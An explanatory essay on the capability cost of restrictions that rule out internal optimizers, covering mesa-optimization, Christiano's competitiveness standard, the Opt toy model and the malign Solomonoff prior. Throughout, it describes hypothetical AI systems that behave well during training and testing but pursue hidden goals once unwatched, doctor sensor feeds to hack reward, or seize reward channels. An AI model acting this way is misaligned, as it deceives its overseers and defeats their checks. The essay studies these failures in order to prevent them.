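# The capability cost of ruling out adversarial optimization inside AI systems

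## What is being ruled out, and how its cost is measured

Developers create most present-day AI systems through automated search. They pick a measure of performance, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the score stops improving. Nobody writes the finished program or decides in advance how it will arrive at its answers. Researchers in AI safety worry that such a program could contain a search of its own, directed at a goal its users do not share. To prevent that, they have proposed limits on design and training, such as less search, shorter planning horizons, human approval of each action, and work that someone can check. These limits may make a system slower, increase the data it needs, or make it worse at its job. Researchers have long disagreed about how large these losses are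 and whether better engineering could recover them, and much of the disagreement depends on what they choose to compare.

### A planner among the forecasters

Suppose an electricity company wants a program that forecasts the next day's demand. It generates an enormous number of candidate programs, runs each on the records of a thousand past days, and keeps the one with the smallest total error. One candidate is a formula that combines temperature, weekday and season. Another is a planner, which contains a model of the world, a goal (say, that the company buys as much gas as possible) and a procedure that compares possible forecasts by how far each would advance the goal. If the planner forecast badly during the selection, the company would discard it, and it could not then increase the company's gas purchases. The planner therefore picks the accurate forecast on all thousand days.

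The formula and the planner have equally good records. Their forecasts would first differ after the company had installed one of them and stopped checking, on the first day when an inflated forecast would sell more gas than an honest one.

The planner is an internal optimizer: a process inside a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard treatment of the idea and calls such a process a "mesa-optimizer" (older texts call it a "daemon"). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a way to do that was carried out by its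 designer and not by the cap.

They also worked out the planner's incentive in a small example. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can alter the agent only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, the learning algorithm replaces its goal with the intended one, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterward, it reaches B three times. With *m* episodes after training, the second strategy yields *m* visits to B and the first yields one. The number of training episodes doesn't affect this comparison, so on these assumptions longer training would not change the agent's choice.

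These assumptions are strong, though. The agent in the grid knows all the rules. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues require that the optimizer have a goal extending beyond the next parameter update, be able to model what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Without the long-lasting goal, the agent immediately and openly heads for B, and training corrects it. Several of the proposed limits target one of these conditions. If they prevented internal optimizers from arising at all, nobody would need to solve the harder problem of giving such optimizers the right goals.

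Selecting for short programs does not obviously solve the problem, because a very short program can simulate a universe in which agents arise, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out. Whether even the smallest circuit for a task can contain an internal optimizer is a separate question. Opinions differ on how likely any of this is in practice. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that it could happen, and said the conditions for it were very poorly understood. Steven Byrnes (2025) goes much further in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, where he expects one recent plan for training agents by reward to produce an AI that cooperates for exactly as long as doing so benefits it.

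### Malign, benign and merely wrong

A system is malign if it optimizes against its user's interests and benign if it does not, however many mistakes it makes. The demand formula that misses a heat wave is benign, but it may still cause a blackout. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who popularized much of this vocabulary, gave the example of a window, which is benign but will not protect anyone from what comes in through it. Benign is thus a much weaker word than safe, because it excludes only failures in which a competent search is working against the user's interests.

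Some cases in between are hard to classify. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate expertly to the red objects instead. The agent deceives nobody and still navigates well in the new maze, but it has learned the wrong goal. Whether it counts as malign depends on what the red objects are and what happens when it reaches them.

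The AI researcher Adam Gleave raised a different difficulty in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. The definition of an internal optimizer depends on a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour. Suppose a system that runs a search were replaced by a gigantic look-up table of its outputs for every possible input. The table contains no search, so it doesn't count as an optimizer, yet it does everything the original did, including any betrayals. Gleave would prefer to ask whether a system keeps pursuing the intended goal in new environments.

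The objection has limited force for real systems, because nobody could store such a table. It has more force against theorems. A proof that covers "all programs without internal search" also covers the table, so a ban on search does not by itself guarantee good conduct. Gleave grants that the notion of an inner agent could be useful to people trying to read a network's internals, which is where the definition's concern with mechanism came from.

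### The benchmark, and what its score leaves out

A restriction is a limit on a system's design or training that is meant to keep the system benign. The natural way to measure its effect on capability is to compare the restricted system with the unrestricted benchmark, the most capable system that the same resources would produce without the restriction. The capability gap is how much worse the restricted system performs than that benchmark, or how much more data or computing time it needs to match it.

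In 2018 Christiano described a specific algorithm that he found useful to keep in mind as the one to beat. It has three parts, all trained at the same time. The first is a pair of networks trained roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The policy network proposes actions, and the value network estimates how well things will turn out. A tree search uses both to look ahead through many sequences of actions, and the networks learn to predict the search's results. The second part is a generative model, which learns to predict the next observation from past actions and observations and so provides the futures that the search looks through. The third is a reward function, a network that learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. People see mainly the sequences that the system rates as most promising.

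Christiano thought that such a system, with very powerful networks, could plausibly outcompete humans decisively. He also thought it unsafe, for two reasons. First, the policy and value networks may have learned wrong goals that happened to score well in training, as with the planner. Second, even if the networks pursued their assigned goal perfectly, the search would still look for action sequences that *look* good to the people who score them. Once plans become too intricate to follow action by action, these people can judge only what the sensors show, and it is generally much easier to control what reaches a sensor than to improve the world.

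Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems: inner alignment, which is matching a system's internal goal to its training objective, and outer alignment, which is matching that objective to what the programmers wanted. Reward hacking is getting a high measured reward in a way the designer did not want. An unrestricted system can do this without having any goal beyond the one it was given.

This complicates the measurement of any capability gap. Suppose the unrestricted benchmark system earns full marks on 95 tasks out of 100, but doctored the camera feed in 30 of them. A restricted system that cannot doctor the feed completes 70. The restricted system loses by 25 tasks on measured reward, but leads by 70 to 65 on what the user wanted. Measured reward can also understate the capability lost, when a restricted system keeps up on every test anyone has thought to run but falls behind on work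 that nobody scores. A figure for the capability lost to a restriction therefore means little unless one knows whether it refers to measured reward or to what the user wanted.

### Christiano's standard

Christiano remarked that one can avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much capability one gives up. He wanted a benign system to match the benchmark with little overhead, or a clear demonstration of why it cannot. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes the aim as building arbitrarily powerful assistants that are competitive with unaligned alternatives and only try to help their operators.

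Let *C* be the cost of the benchmark and *D* the extra cost of the benign system, including research and running costs. "Small" here means sublinear, and Christiano counts an approach as a success if *D*/*C* shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. If *D* is always a fifth of *C*, the overhead is linear and stays at 20 percent. If *D* grows like the square root of *C*, a benchmark that costs 10,000 units has an overhead of 100, or 1 percent, and one that costs 100 million has an overhead of 10,000, or 0.01 percent.

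Christiano gave a sample calculation for a scheme in which an overseer (the person, model or combination of both that judges a system's actions) supervises a much faster agent. He assumed that making the agent robust slows training by 10 percent, that training calls on the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and that one call takes as much compute as 1,000 runs. The overhead is then 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. If the scheme needs a chain of ever stronger agents, total training time could multiply by the length of the chain. But if each agent takes only a fifth as long to train as its successor, the total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 times the training time of the last agent. Christiano said he would be happy with an overhead of about 20 percent. These figures were hopes with no experiments behind them, and by his own stricter test, an overhead that stayed at 20 percent would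 still be a failure.

Christiano gives two reasons for setting such a demanding standard. The first is competition. If benign systems are markedly weaker, whoever accepts the greatest risk will have the strongest systems. Preventing that takes agreements between companies and between countries, which get harder to reach as the required sacrifice in capability grows. The second is that, although people can usually see whether a proposal forbids a useful technique, it is very hard to foresee how much capability the ban will eventually sacrifice, and very easy to convince oneself that it will probably be fine.

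### Does an efficient benign system exist, and can anyone find it?

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to the second half of the standard, the demand for a clear demonstration where matching fails. In a 2017 exchange about the disagreement between Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favoured designing AI from clean theoretical principles, Dai argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist somewhere in the space of possible minds, so there could hardly be a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. He still expected them to take much more time and money, for many untidy reasons. A system that serves complicated human values is itself more complicated, which makes it harder to design, maintain and secure. An impossibility proof would cover only a tiny part of the space of designs, and people who needed convincing would assume that some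 other design escapes it.

Christiano replied that he wanted a recipe for building a benign system, not an argument that one exists. The recipe would turn a research programme's hardware, model class and training algorithm into a benign system that competes with the programme's own product, and the extra effort would grow more slowly than the programme itself. He expected to find a recipe for some programmes and to show that none exists for others, which would be reason enough to treat those others with care. His candidate for the second group was a system that learns a model of how people judge translations and then searches for the translation that the model rates highest. He admitted that this case could well defeat his most ambitious goal.

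Dai further objected that there might be a recipe for technique A and another for technique B, but none for the more powerful system that combines them. Christiano agreed that some combinations would bring new problems, and proposed working through the combinations in the order developers seemed likely to use them.

Dai is surely right about existence. The harmless formula also exists, with the same error as the planner on the same thousand days, but the company still has to find it and have grounds for trusting that it is not the planner. On this reading, Dai and Christiano agree on where the cost lies and differ over whether researchers can reach a precise conclusion about it. One participant in the exchange described what a partly precise conclusion might look like: researchers keep making aligned versions of existing algorithms, each version turns out to lack some source of power that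 the original had, and there is good reason to believe that this will never end. A sceptic replied that nobody could yet define an "aligned version", so nobody would know whether the attempts were succeeding.

The participants also did not agree on a rough size for the gap. The same sceptic thought it extremely likely that opaque agents with few constraints and rich access to the world would beat anything with those properties toned down. Christiano asked why the extra work should obviously be on the order of 100 percent rather than 1 percent, and said both seemed plausible to him.

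Some gaps have since turned out to be measurable, at least for mild interventions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) considers whether training a language model on human preferences damages its abilities. Its answer for large models is an "almost-categorical no", and they tended to do better than their raw counterparts. This is a reason not to assume a loss, but a raw model is a weak baseline. The unrestricted benchmark would be the best model that the same feedback and computing power could have produced with no concern for harmlessness. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic also treats it as routine to check that a fix for some misbehaviour does not erode general capability. The company acknowledges there that success in this kind of work is judged by proxies such as public benchmarks, which a planner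 of the sort described above would pass.

### Where the loss falls

A restriction can increase the computing time required. The restricted system may need more steps to reach the same answer, or the developer may have to train several systems instead of one. This is the mildest form of loss, because a developer with enough hardware can make up for it.

Ruling out adversarial optimization can also require more data, or more questions to humans. Hubinger and colleagues point out that to push a learning algorithm towards the intended goal, a developer needs training situations that expose every simpler wrong goal. If simplicity means length in bits, there are up to about a million goals shorter than one of 20 bits, and about a billion shorter than one of 30, so in the worst case the difficulty grows exponentially with the complexity of what the user wants. If each situation eliminated half of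 the remaining goals, 20 situations would be enough to get from a million to one. But somebody has to find such situations, and an optimizer that already knows what training rewards would behave well in all of them.

Some plans are also lost entirely, because the restricted system never finds them or nobody carries them out. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could have done for them. A faster computer for the AI would not recover those plans. A better overseer might, perhaps one with AI assistants to break the argument into steps.

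Christiano's 20 percent figure adds the overseer's time and the agent's time in a single unit, which is reasonable while the overseer is mostly a machine. Human experts' time converts poorly to that unit, and the loss from a plan that nobody found can't be converted at all.

### What a proof about one restricted class can show

Write *R* for the systems that satisfy some restriction, *B* for all benign systems and *P* for all systems whatever. Suppose that the restriction does its job, so that everything in *R* is benign. For a fixed budget, let *v* be the best performance that a developer can reach within a class. Then

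*v*(*R*) ≤ *v*(*B*) ≤ *v*(*P*).

Even if a theorem shows that *v*(*R*) is smaller than *v*(*P*), *v*(*B*) could lie anywhere between them. Spreadsheets are benign, for example, but a proof that no spreadsheet plays Go well would not show that no benign program does. If the best system in the restricted class scores 60 points and the unrestricted benchmark reaches 90, the restriction lowers the best score by 30 points. Requiring systems to be benign might not lower it at all, because the restriction may have excluded benign systems that score 90.

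To show that benign systems as such are weaker, someone would have to prove that every system at 90 points is malign, or that no practical method can both find a benign one and give grounds for trusting it. That is far harder, and most results in this area do not attempt it. The Opt problem, which is whether a benign system can match what anyone could do with a perfect black-box optimizer, comes closer to testing whether benign systems as such are weaker. The chain of inequalities also depends on its first assumption, that *R* lies inside *B*. If the restriction admits malign systems, as a ban on search admits Gleave's table, that assumption fails, and a high score for the restricted class is no evidence that benign systems can do well.

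A gap that a theorem establishes is fundamental if no engineering can remove it within the stated formal model. Under different assumptions, engineering may be able to remove it. The researcher Jessica Taylor, describing Christiano's outlook, gave an example from statistics: when the inputs a model meets in use differ recognizably from those in training, the training data alone cannot show whether the model will generalize, since a model that will and one that won't may agree on all of that data. Likewise, if the electricity company's only evidence is past forecasts, it cannot tell the formula from the planner, however it selects between them. If it can also inspect the code, the impossibility result no longer applies. The remaining gap is an engineering gap, a loss that shrinks with better methods, data, computing power or overseers. In this case, the missing method is a reliable way of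 reading programs.

A conditional result is a theorem that holds only if some unproved assumption is true. The usual assumption is P ≠ NP, which says, roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Taylor noted that computer scientists have no proof of this but still find it useful for separating tractable problems from hopeless ones. A capability gap that depends on P ≠ NP is worth taking seriously, but the assumption could be false. Even if it is true, it concerns the hardest instances of a problem, which may be rare among those a user brings.

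## A safe match for a perfect black-box optimizer

It is hard to prove anything about neural networks because nobody can say exactly what their training will find. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano (2019) therefore replaced training with Opt, an imaginary box that always finds the best answer. The Opt problem is whether someone with this box could build a benign AI as capable as the obvious dangerous one.

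### The box and the dangerous AI

Opt accepts any program *U* that reads a string of *n* bits and returns a number. It outputs the string that gives the largest number, and it takes *n* times as long as running *U* once. For *n* = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that ran *U* a billion times a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Opt would take as long as 100 runs, or a ten-millionth of a second.

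Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can also search for programs, and Christiano's benchmark needs only two such searches. It starts with records from many sensors, one of which reports a reward. In the first search, *U* runs each string as a program that predicts the records, then scores its accuracy. Opt outputs the best predictor, *M*, which serves as a world model. In the second search, *U* runs each string inside *M* as a policy, a rule for choosing an action after each observation, and adds up the reward that *M* predicts. Opt outputs the policy with the highest total, π. If *M* and π are each 1,000 bits long, the two searches take 2,000 evaluations, while trying every program would take about 2¹⁰⁰¹.

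Christiano expects that this AI may competently acquire influence if it has a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to tamper with, because influence helps it earn reward. In a comment summarizing the problem, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the most obvious danger was that the AI would try to seize the reward channel. In either case, the policy does exactly what the second search selected it for. It might also contain an internal optimizer with some other goal, since Opt selects only by score.

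### What a benign version has to achieve

Christiano wants the benign version of the AI to acquire influence just as effectively, but to use it to give people security and the resources to reflect and grow wiser, and to remain responsive to their instructions. He again wants the proportional overhead to shrink towards zero, but here he would accept a constant factor. The benign version must therefore use Opt too, because any ordinary search would be far too slow, and it can call Opt only a few times.

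Christiano hopes to use Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, which answers questions using all the knowledge in π. People could ask π⁺ what to do in a situation, and its answer would draw on the same knowledge that makes π good at acquiring influence. If π has 10,000 bits and π⁺ needs 200 more, finding π⁺ takes 10,200 evaluations, compared with 10,000 for π. The overhead is 2 percent if each evaluation takes the same amount of compute.

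But nobody knows what *U* should be in the search for π⁺. If it rewards answers that people like, Opt will find the most likeable answers, true or not. It is also unclear what it means for a policy to know something. Christiano suggests that π knows whatever an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π earns a high reward. If π always sells its copper in May, for example, the reasoner might conclude that copper is usually cheaper in June. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a program that can score answers, or shown that a suitable π⁺ is only slightly longer than π.

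### Why iterated amplification needs too many calls

Christiano already had a candidate method for neural networks, iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for its human overseer. The overseer breaks a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. With the improved model's help, the overseer can handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate the overseer's part, so the overseer doesn't have to work through every training question.

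One test task repeats a fixed shuffle of 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 20 shuffles, the overseer asks the model where it is after 10, and then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. The untrained model gives random answers, but the overseer can work out two or three shuffles without its help. Once the model has learned these, the overseer can use its answers to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and up to 63 after two more rounds.

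The paper compares amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification solved all five toy tasks, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The doubled computation is a measured capability gap, but ordinary training was given all the correct answers, which real users of amplification would not have. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real questions in this way. They also did not test whether the resulting models were benign.

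A neural network learns in many small steps, and at each step its current version can help judge the next, so one training run can include any number of generations. Dai asked what would stop an update from making the model worse at judging. Christiano replied that training could give half its weight to the real task and half to the questions that come up in judging. He acknowledged that these questions change as the model does, and that the approach requires that learning both tasks not be much harder than learning one.

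Opt has no intermediate steps, so a policy can become part of the *U* that judges its successor only after Opt returns it. Five generations of overseers therefore require five calls, and a harder task may require hundreds, while the dangerous AI needs just one call for its policy. Debate, a related method in which AI systems argue before a judge, has a similar problem.

Christiano mentions one possible escape. Suppose that several copies of a policy half as long oversee each new policy. A policy of 1,024 bits then has overseers of 512 bits, which had overseers of 256 bits, and so on. Since a search costs one evaluation per bit, the whole chain costs

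1,024 + 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 2,047 evaluations,

or just under twice the cost of the last search. That would meet his minimum requirement of a constant factor, although the overhead would not shrink as the policies grew.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to run the overseers in each safe evaluation. If running a policy takes time proportional to its length, four half-length overseers add twice the policy's own running time to each evaluation, which is still a constant factor. A more serious concern is that a 1,024-bit policy may contain facts that do not fit into a 512-bit one, so it is unclear whether any number of copies of the shorter policy can understand what the longer one is doing. Christiano thought it more likely that a solution would avoid anything like amplification.

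### What Opt can find, and what it can only check

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need, offers another way to describe the difficulty. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a program can check all 44,850 pairs in a moment, but nobody knows a way to find a group of 300 mutual friends that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

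A box that gave only yes-or-no answers to NP questions could be used to find the same string as Opt, one bit at a time. Suppose the highest score is 90 and the only string that reaches it is 101. We first ask whether any string beginning with 1 scores 90 (yes), then whether any beginning with 11 does (no, so the second bit is 0), then whether 101 does (yes). Finding a 100-bit string this way takes 100 questions, plus a few more at the start to find the highest score.

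An NP question is whether something exists that passes a quick test. The next level of the polynomial hierarchy includes the class Σ₂P, whose questions have the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* passes the test?" In chess, one good move is enough to answer "can I capture the queen now?", but answering "do I have a move after which no reply puts me in check?" means checking moves against every possible reply. A chessboard allows few enough replies to try them all, but a policy may face 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to try.

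Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification experiments, pointed out in the comments that the owner of a finished policy can use Opt to search for an input on which the policy misbehaves. *U* runs the policy on an input and returns a number for how bad the result is, and one call to Opt finds the worst input. If the policy behaves acceptably on that input, it behaves acceptably on every other input too. Ordinary testing gives no such assurance, since a million random tests would have less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of finding a single bad input among 2¹⁰⁰.

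Searching for a policy with a good worst case is harder, because *U* would have to read a policy and return its score on its worst input. Computing that score means either trying every input, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs for 100-bit inputs, or calling Opt from inside the program that Opt is evaluating, which the rules do not allow. Opt can answer NP questions, but this search is a Σ₂P problem.

An obvious repair is to alternate between two searches. The first finds a policy that does well on every input in a list, which starts empty. The second finds that policy's worst input and adds it to the list. The searches repeat until no bad input remains. Each round takes two calls to the optimizer, but the number of rounds isn't guaranteed to be small, because a new policy may behave well on every listed input and badly on an unlisted one.

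### Doing nothing as a last resort

Shlegeris also noted that Opt is already enough to build a system that at worst does nothing. The owner obtains a policy by any method, uses Opt to search for an input on which the policy behaves badly, and runs the policy only if the search finds none. If the inputs are 1,000 bits long, the search adds 1,000 evaluations to the benchmark's 2,000. An AI that reads long sensor records would have much longer inputs, so the search could account for the largest share of the evaluations.

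The greater loss is in capability. A policy that would misbehave on one input in 2¹⁰⁰ has to stay switched off, even if it might never receive that input. If the most capable policies all have some such flaw, the owner is left with a benign system that accomplishes nothing, and the capability gap equals the benchmark's entire performance. A better way to find policies could narrow the gap, but Shlegeris argues that a direct search with Opt cannot provide one.

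A commenter named Ofer doubted that the check would work at all, because any program Opt returns may contain an internal optimizer, and a deceptive one could behave differently on inputs its owner can test. Christiano thought this was fine because the search will find any input on which the policy would behave badly, and a policy that would behave well on every input is nothing to worry about.

He is right about a policy that merely tries to recognize a test. For example, the electricity company's planner inflates its forecast once the company stops checking, but it can detect that change only from its input. Opt can produce the same input during the test, including any date or message that reveals the checking has stopped. A fixed program that responds badly to that input in use will also respond badly to it in the test.

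Ofer then asked what "test" meant. Opt can only maximize a program, so some program has to judge whether the behaviour on a given input is bad, and he was not sure that anyone could write one. Human researchers could not do the judging, because Opt cannot consult them 100 times in a ten-millionth of a second. Christiano replied that he hoped to get the judge mostly from Opt itself, perhaps by having the original search return useful auxiliary functions along with a policy. He also argued that anyone unable to recognize bad behaviour on a particular input would be in trouble with outer alignment anyway.

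Ofer's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. A policy can misbehave undetected wherever the judge wrongly approves its behavior, because a search for inputs that the judge rejects will never find those cases. The check is useful only if the owner has a trustworthy judge, and the scoring program for π⁺ has much the same problem.

### Neither a construction nor a proof

In the 2019 discussion, no one found a benign design that matches the benchmark or proved that none exists. Dai explained why a proof might be hard to find, using an analogy between complexity classes and the questions that AI designers and cryptographers face. The table also includes co-NP, the class of questions about whether no counterexample exists, and Π₂P, the class of questions about whether every *x* has some *y* that defeats it.

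| Class | Question about AI | Question about ciphers | How cryptographers deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Does this design have a flaw? | Can anyone break this cipher? | Individual researchers find a break |
| co-NP | Is this design free of flaws? | Is this cipher secure? | Many people try to break it and fail |
| Σ₂P | Is there a design without flaws? | Is there a fast and secure cipher? | The whole field enters a public contest |
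| Π₂P | Does every design have a flaw? | Is every cipher above a certain speed insecure? | They leave it unsolved |

On this view, aligned AI could be impossible even if no argument for its impossibility is short enough for a person to follow. Christiano replied that impossible design problems often come with an argument for their impossibility, though he agreed that this is not certain. Dai's comparison with ciphers gives some reason to doubt that this holds for aligned AI, since cryptographers have had plenty of practice and still have no such arguments.

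Dai suggested first solving an easier problem, designing a benign AI with no limit on its calls to Opt. If even that couldn't be solved, a competitive version would look hopeless. Christiano was willing to allow a polynomial slowdown but did not want to drop the limit altogether, because it narrows the range of designs to consider and makes an impossibility argument easier to construct.

Christiano was more interested in another variation, in which Opt works by brute force and takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Anyone could write the dangerous AI as a program today, although it would be absurdly slow. Competing with it should be easier, because a designer can look inside the search and use an enormous amount of computation. For instance, checking one policy on all inputs of *n* bits would take no more runs than finding the policy did. Christiano said that failing even here would make him relatively pessimistic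 about aligning machine learning. He considered failure with the fast version of Opt only slightly bad news, since a long series of small training steps may be easier to make safe than a single perfect optimization. Two years later, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* still described most work on inner alignment as informal or semi-formal, except for a little work on minimal circuits.

### A gap that depends on unproved assumptions

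A proof that no method using Opt can find policies with a good worst case in polynomial time would establish a fundamental gap within the model, at least for this way of building a benign AI. With today's mathematics, though, the proof would almost certainly depend on an unproven assumption.

If P = NP, checking whether a policy has a bad input would take only polynomial time, so *U* could include the check, and searching for a policy with a good worst case would be possible. An unconditional proof of the gap would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. It would need something stronger still, since P ≠ NP is not known to imply that a machine that can answer NP questions cannot efficiently answer Σ₂P questions. The usual assumption is that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its second level, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

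Christiano might not be satisfied even if P = NP. Suppose the new algorithm needed no more compute than Opt. The inner search for a bad input would take 100 runs of the policy, and the outer search would repeat that search 100 times, for a total of 10,000 runs compared with the benchmark's 100. The overhead would be a factor of *n*, which grows with the length of the strings.

Treating every policy as a black box would avoid the assumption. If people could run a policy but not read its code, a theorist could prove a gap by counting the necessary runs, but real policies have code. Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist who wrote his doctoral thesis on such black boxes, recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that some boxes would make P equal to NP and others would make them differ. An argument that works equally well with any box therefore cannot settle whether P equals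 NP.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect people or machines to find one in his lifetime. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about arithmetic with polynomials. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) quotes an Oxford researcher as saying that the original problem still needs new methods, in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

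Other assumptions of this kind have recently turned out to be false. For decades, the best methods for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, took roughly *n*² steps. The best methods for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of *n* points in a network (APSP) took about *n*³. Theorists assumed that no method could do substantially better on either problem. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. It lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save about 1 percent of the work, but the algorithm's enormous constant factors would add far more work than that.

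The effect on theory was much larger. One example is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* points in the plane lie on a line. Theorists had shown that a substantially faster method for this problem would give a substantially faster method for 3SUM, and took this as evidence that no faster method for the points problem exists. The proof is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have no faster method for it either, so the question is open again. Similarly, if the assumption behind a conditional capability gap turned out to be false, we could lose the evidence for the gap without anyone having learned how to build the benign system.

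Later in October, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula with *n* variables can be true grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case, was also refuted. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. This does not make P equal to NP. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √*n* is also less than exponential, but it still comes to 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

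OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm starts to do better than trying every possibility only at about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support, but nobody can solve practical problems any faster. Fortnow similarly points out that P and NP could turn out to be equal through an algorithm too slow ever to use.

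## Choosing the smallest or fastest program

Opt returns the program that scores highest, but many programs can tie for the highest score. The electricity company's formula and planner, for example, have identical records over a thousand days. A developer needs another criterion to choose between tied programs, and the right one might exclude internal optimizers. The obvious options are to prefer the shortest, smallest or fastest program.

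Every learner needs such a preference. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We know only that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions do that, and they are split equally among the 19 numbers that 0 could become. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, but the remainder of *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 after division by 19 also fits the three observations, and it turns 0 into 9.

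### Weighting every program by its length

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, favors short programs. It gives every possible program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

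Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives a limit on how much worse a predictor that combines programs in this way can do than any one of them. A predictor loses 1 bit when it gave a probability of 1/2 to what actually happened, 2 bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. Suppose one of the programs forecasts well and is 500 bits long. The combined probability of any sequence of events is a weighted sum of the programs' probabilities, so it is at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the probability the good program gave. The combined predictor therefore loses at most 500 bits more in total than the good program, even over a billion predictions.

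But no computer can run the full method. Sterkenburg summarizes an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. A computer can also produce this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. A method that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

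### Agents inside short programs

Christiano argued that agents could take control of Solomonoff induction's predictions, and Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Solomonoff induction weights programs by length, regardless of running time. A very short program can specify simple physical laws and a starting state, then run them until intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that someone in another universe is using Solomonoff induction, and guess which part of their universe a short program would read as its output. They could make that output match the user's data until the user faced an important decision, then change it to suit themselves.

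Xu roughly estimated the length of a program that simulates a universe with intelligent life, using Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. He allowed 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for where to read the output. The total is 16 bytes, though he thought anything from 10 to 1,000 was reasonable. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the description of the agents' universe would be a tiny part of any program that accounts for them.

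The agents can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guessed that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they might influence, and about one decision in a thousand. Ignoring everything else would multiply their weight in the cases they care about by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

Xu argued that a program which predicts well and later turns malign need not be longer than one which simply predicts well, because the agents decide to switch themselves and nobody has to write the switch into the program. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions how the agents could find out what users of Solomonoff induction will see, since it is uncomputable and the agents cannot run it.

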